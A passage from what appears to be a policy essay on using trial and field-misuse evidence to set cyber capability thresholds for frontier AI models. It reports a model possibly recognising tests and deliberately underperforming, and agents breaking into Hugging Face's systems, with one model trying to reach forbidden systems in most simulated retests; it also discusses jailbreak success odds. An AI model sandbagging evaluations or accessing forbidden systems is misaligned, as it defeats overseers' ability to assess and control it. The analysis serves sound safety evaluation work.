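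What a developer should do with an undecided result depends on the cost of each mistake. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a threshold, stronger protections are worthwhile when the chance that the model has reached the threshold is greater than

F ÷ (F + M)

If failing to notice that a model has crossed the threshold would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the chance that the model has crossed it is above 5 per cent.

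Suppose a developer starts with a 20 per cent estimate that its model has reached the threshold, then runs a trial that finds no significant effect. If the trial had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting uplift at that level, as the RAND comparison of novices had for an 18-point effect, the estimate falls to 13 per cent. That is still above 5 per cent, so the developer should keep the protections. If the trial had a 90 per cent chance, the same result lowers the estimate to about 2.6 per cent, and the protections are no longer justified.

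False alarms do harm when they lead companies to restrict models unnecessarily. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or block some legitimate work, including by people defending computer systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training, and estimates that monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use. A company that restricted every model this heavily would also delay fixing flaws that attackers could find.

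A missed threshold is easier to correct if the developer still controls the model. Righetti, of METR, argues that a company can accept a higher risk for a few months between trials if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten safeguards later. That reasoning fails for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take them back. It also fails where one mistake could be catastrophic. He recommends deciding in advance which results would trigger the use of safeguards, and building those safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, since they can take months to develop.

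### For and against field evidence

The best reason to use field evidence is that it comes from the people a threshold is meant to guard against, who attack real targets with whatever help they can find.

Field evidence could also reveal abilities that a model did not show in testing. Mowshowitz worries that GPT-6.2 Astra may recognise tests and deliberately underperform on them, and notes that it showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. Offenders' requests could avoid this problem because they are not tests, although a model might still mistake them for tests.

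The main objection to basing thresholds on evidence about real offenders is that it always concerns a model earlier than the one being considered for release, because nobody can misuse a model in the field before they have access to it. The records are also incomplete, and what they show depends on the safeguards in place at the time. A trial can test an unreleased model with its safeguards off, but it may take longer than the company is willing to delay the release, and its participants work under artificial conditions.

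OpenAI has a method that partly solves the timing problem. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the last reply, and has the new model write another. Counting the unsafe replies gives a forecast of how often the new model will produce them after release. When OpenAI used the method on a model it had already released, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer problems. But the method uses only requests that people made to the old model, so it would miss any attacks that beginners attempt only because the new model is better.

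The commentary on OpenAI's 2025 framework makes the more hopeful argument that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse occurs, at least for models that a company can withdraw. This is plausible for fraud and ordinary hacking, where offenders make many attempts, but it is a weak basis for decisions about biological weapons, because the first successful use could cause large-scale harm.

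### Four uses of field evidence

Field evidence can help developers choose which threats to test. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns well-defended targets, but the firewall attacker gave up on those and broke into hundreds of weaker ones. A model could be far below Critical and still make such a campaign easy for a beginner. A trial modeled on this case would give novices an agent and many poorly protected practice networks, then count how many networks they broke into within a week.

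OpenAI has already turned one incident into a test. Before Astra's release, agents running one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then recreated that opportunity in a simulated environment. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach forbidden systems in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This incident involved a model rather than a criminal, but developers could build tests from criminals' methods in the same way.

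Developers could also use field evidence to calibrate trial results. Suppose 30 per cent of novices with an agent get into a practice network in a trial, while records from a comparable released model show that 6 per cent of low-skilled users who try get into a real one. The developer could then divide the next model's trial success rate by about five to estimate the rate for real networks. This correction would be rough and should apply only to similar tasks and safeguards. Developers could refine it over time by publishing forecasts before release and comparing them with later misuse.

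After release, a developer can use the same records to check whether its safeguards work. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, someone who made 30 attempts would have a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Other safeguards might still stop them, so the developer also needs to know how many attempts people make before it bans them and what they obtain in the meantime, which a test that records only refusals doesn't measure.

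The fourth use is to reopen a decision when agreed indicators change. A developer could track the number of accounts through which low-skilled attackers use its model inside victims' networks. If the normal figure is four a month, and accounts appear independently, ten or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1 per cent of months, so a trigger set at ten would raise a false alarm about once in ten years. If the true rate doubled to eight, the trigger would have a 63 per cent chance of going off within three months.

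The indicator has to account for changes in detection and in the number of customers, or a better filter could trigger it. The response should depend on how much harm a delay could do. A developer could tighten safeguards at once, run a targeted trial, and then loosen the safeguards if the trial rules out uplift at the agreed level. An independent reviewer could check that the developer acts when the indicator is triggered, since a company might otherwise explain away a rise that threatened a profitable release.

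### Why calm is not enough

A fall in misuse is weaker evidence than a rise, because safeguards can hide a large increase in what a model can do. Suppose an old model without safeguards would let 20 beginners break into a company, but its safeguards stop 80 per cent of them, so four succeed. A new model without safeguards would let 400 succeed, but its safeguards stop 99 per cent, so four succeed again. Field observers would see no change, although the new model is 20 times as dangerous without its safeguards. If somebody stole or copied it, or found a reliable way around its safeguards, all 400 could succeed.

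For the same reason, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is more directly relevant to a threshold that refers to capability before safeguards than a low level of observed misuse in the field is. Its results come from models with their cyber safeguards off.

A lack of observed harm is also evidence only about models that people have already used. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's Zero Energy network, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months later, succeeded on every attempt that ran to the end. Even complete and accurate records showing that no beginner had done harm with Sol would not have shown that Astra was below a threshold. Such records could support leaving Sol's safeguards as they were, but before loosening Astra's safeguards, OpenAI would have needed to test Astra without them.
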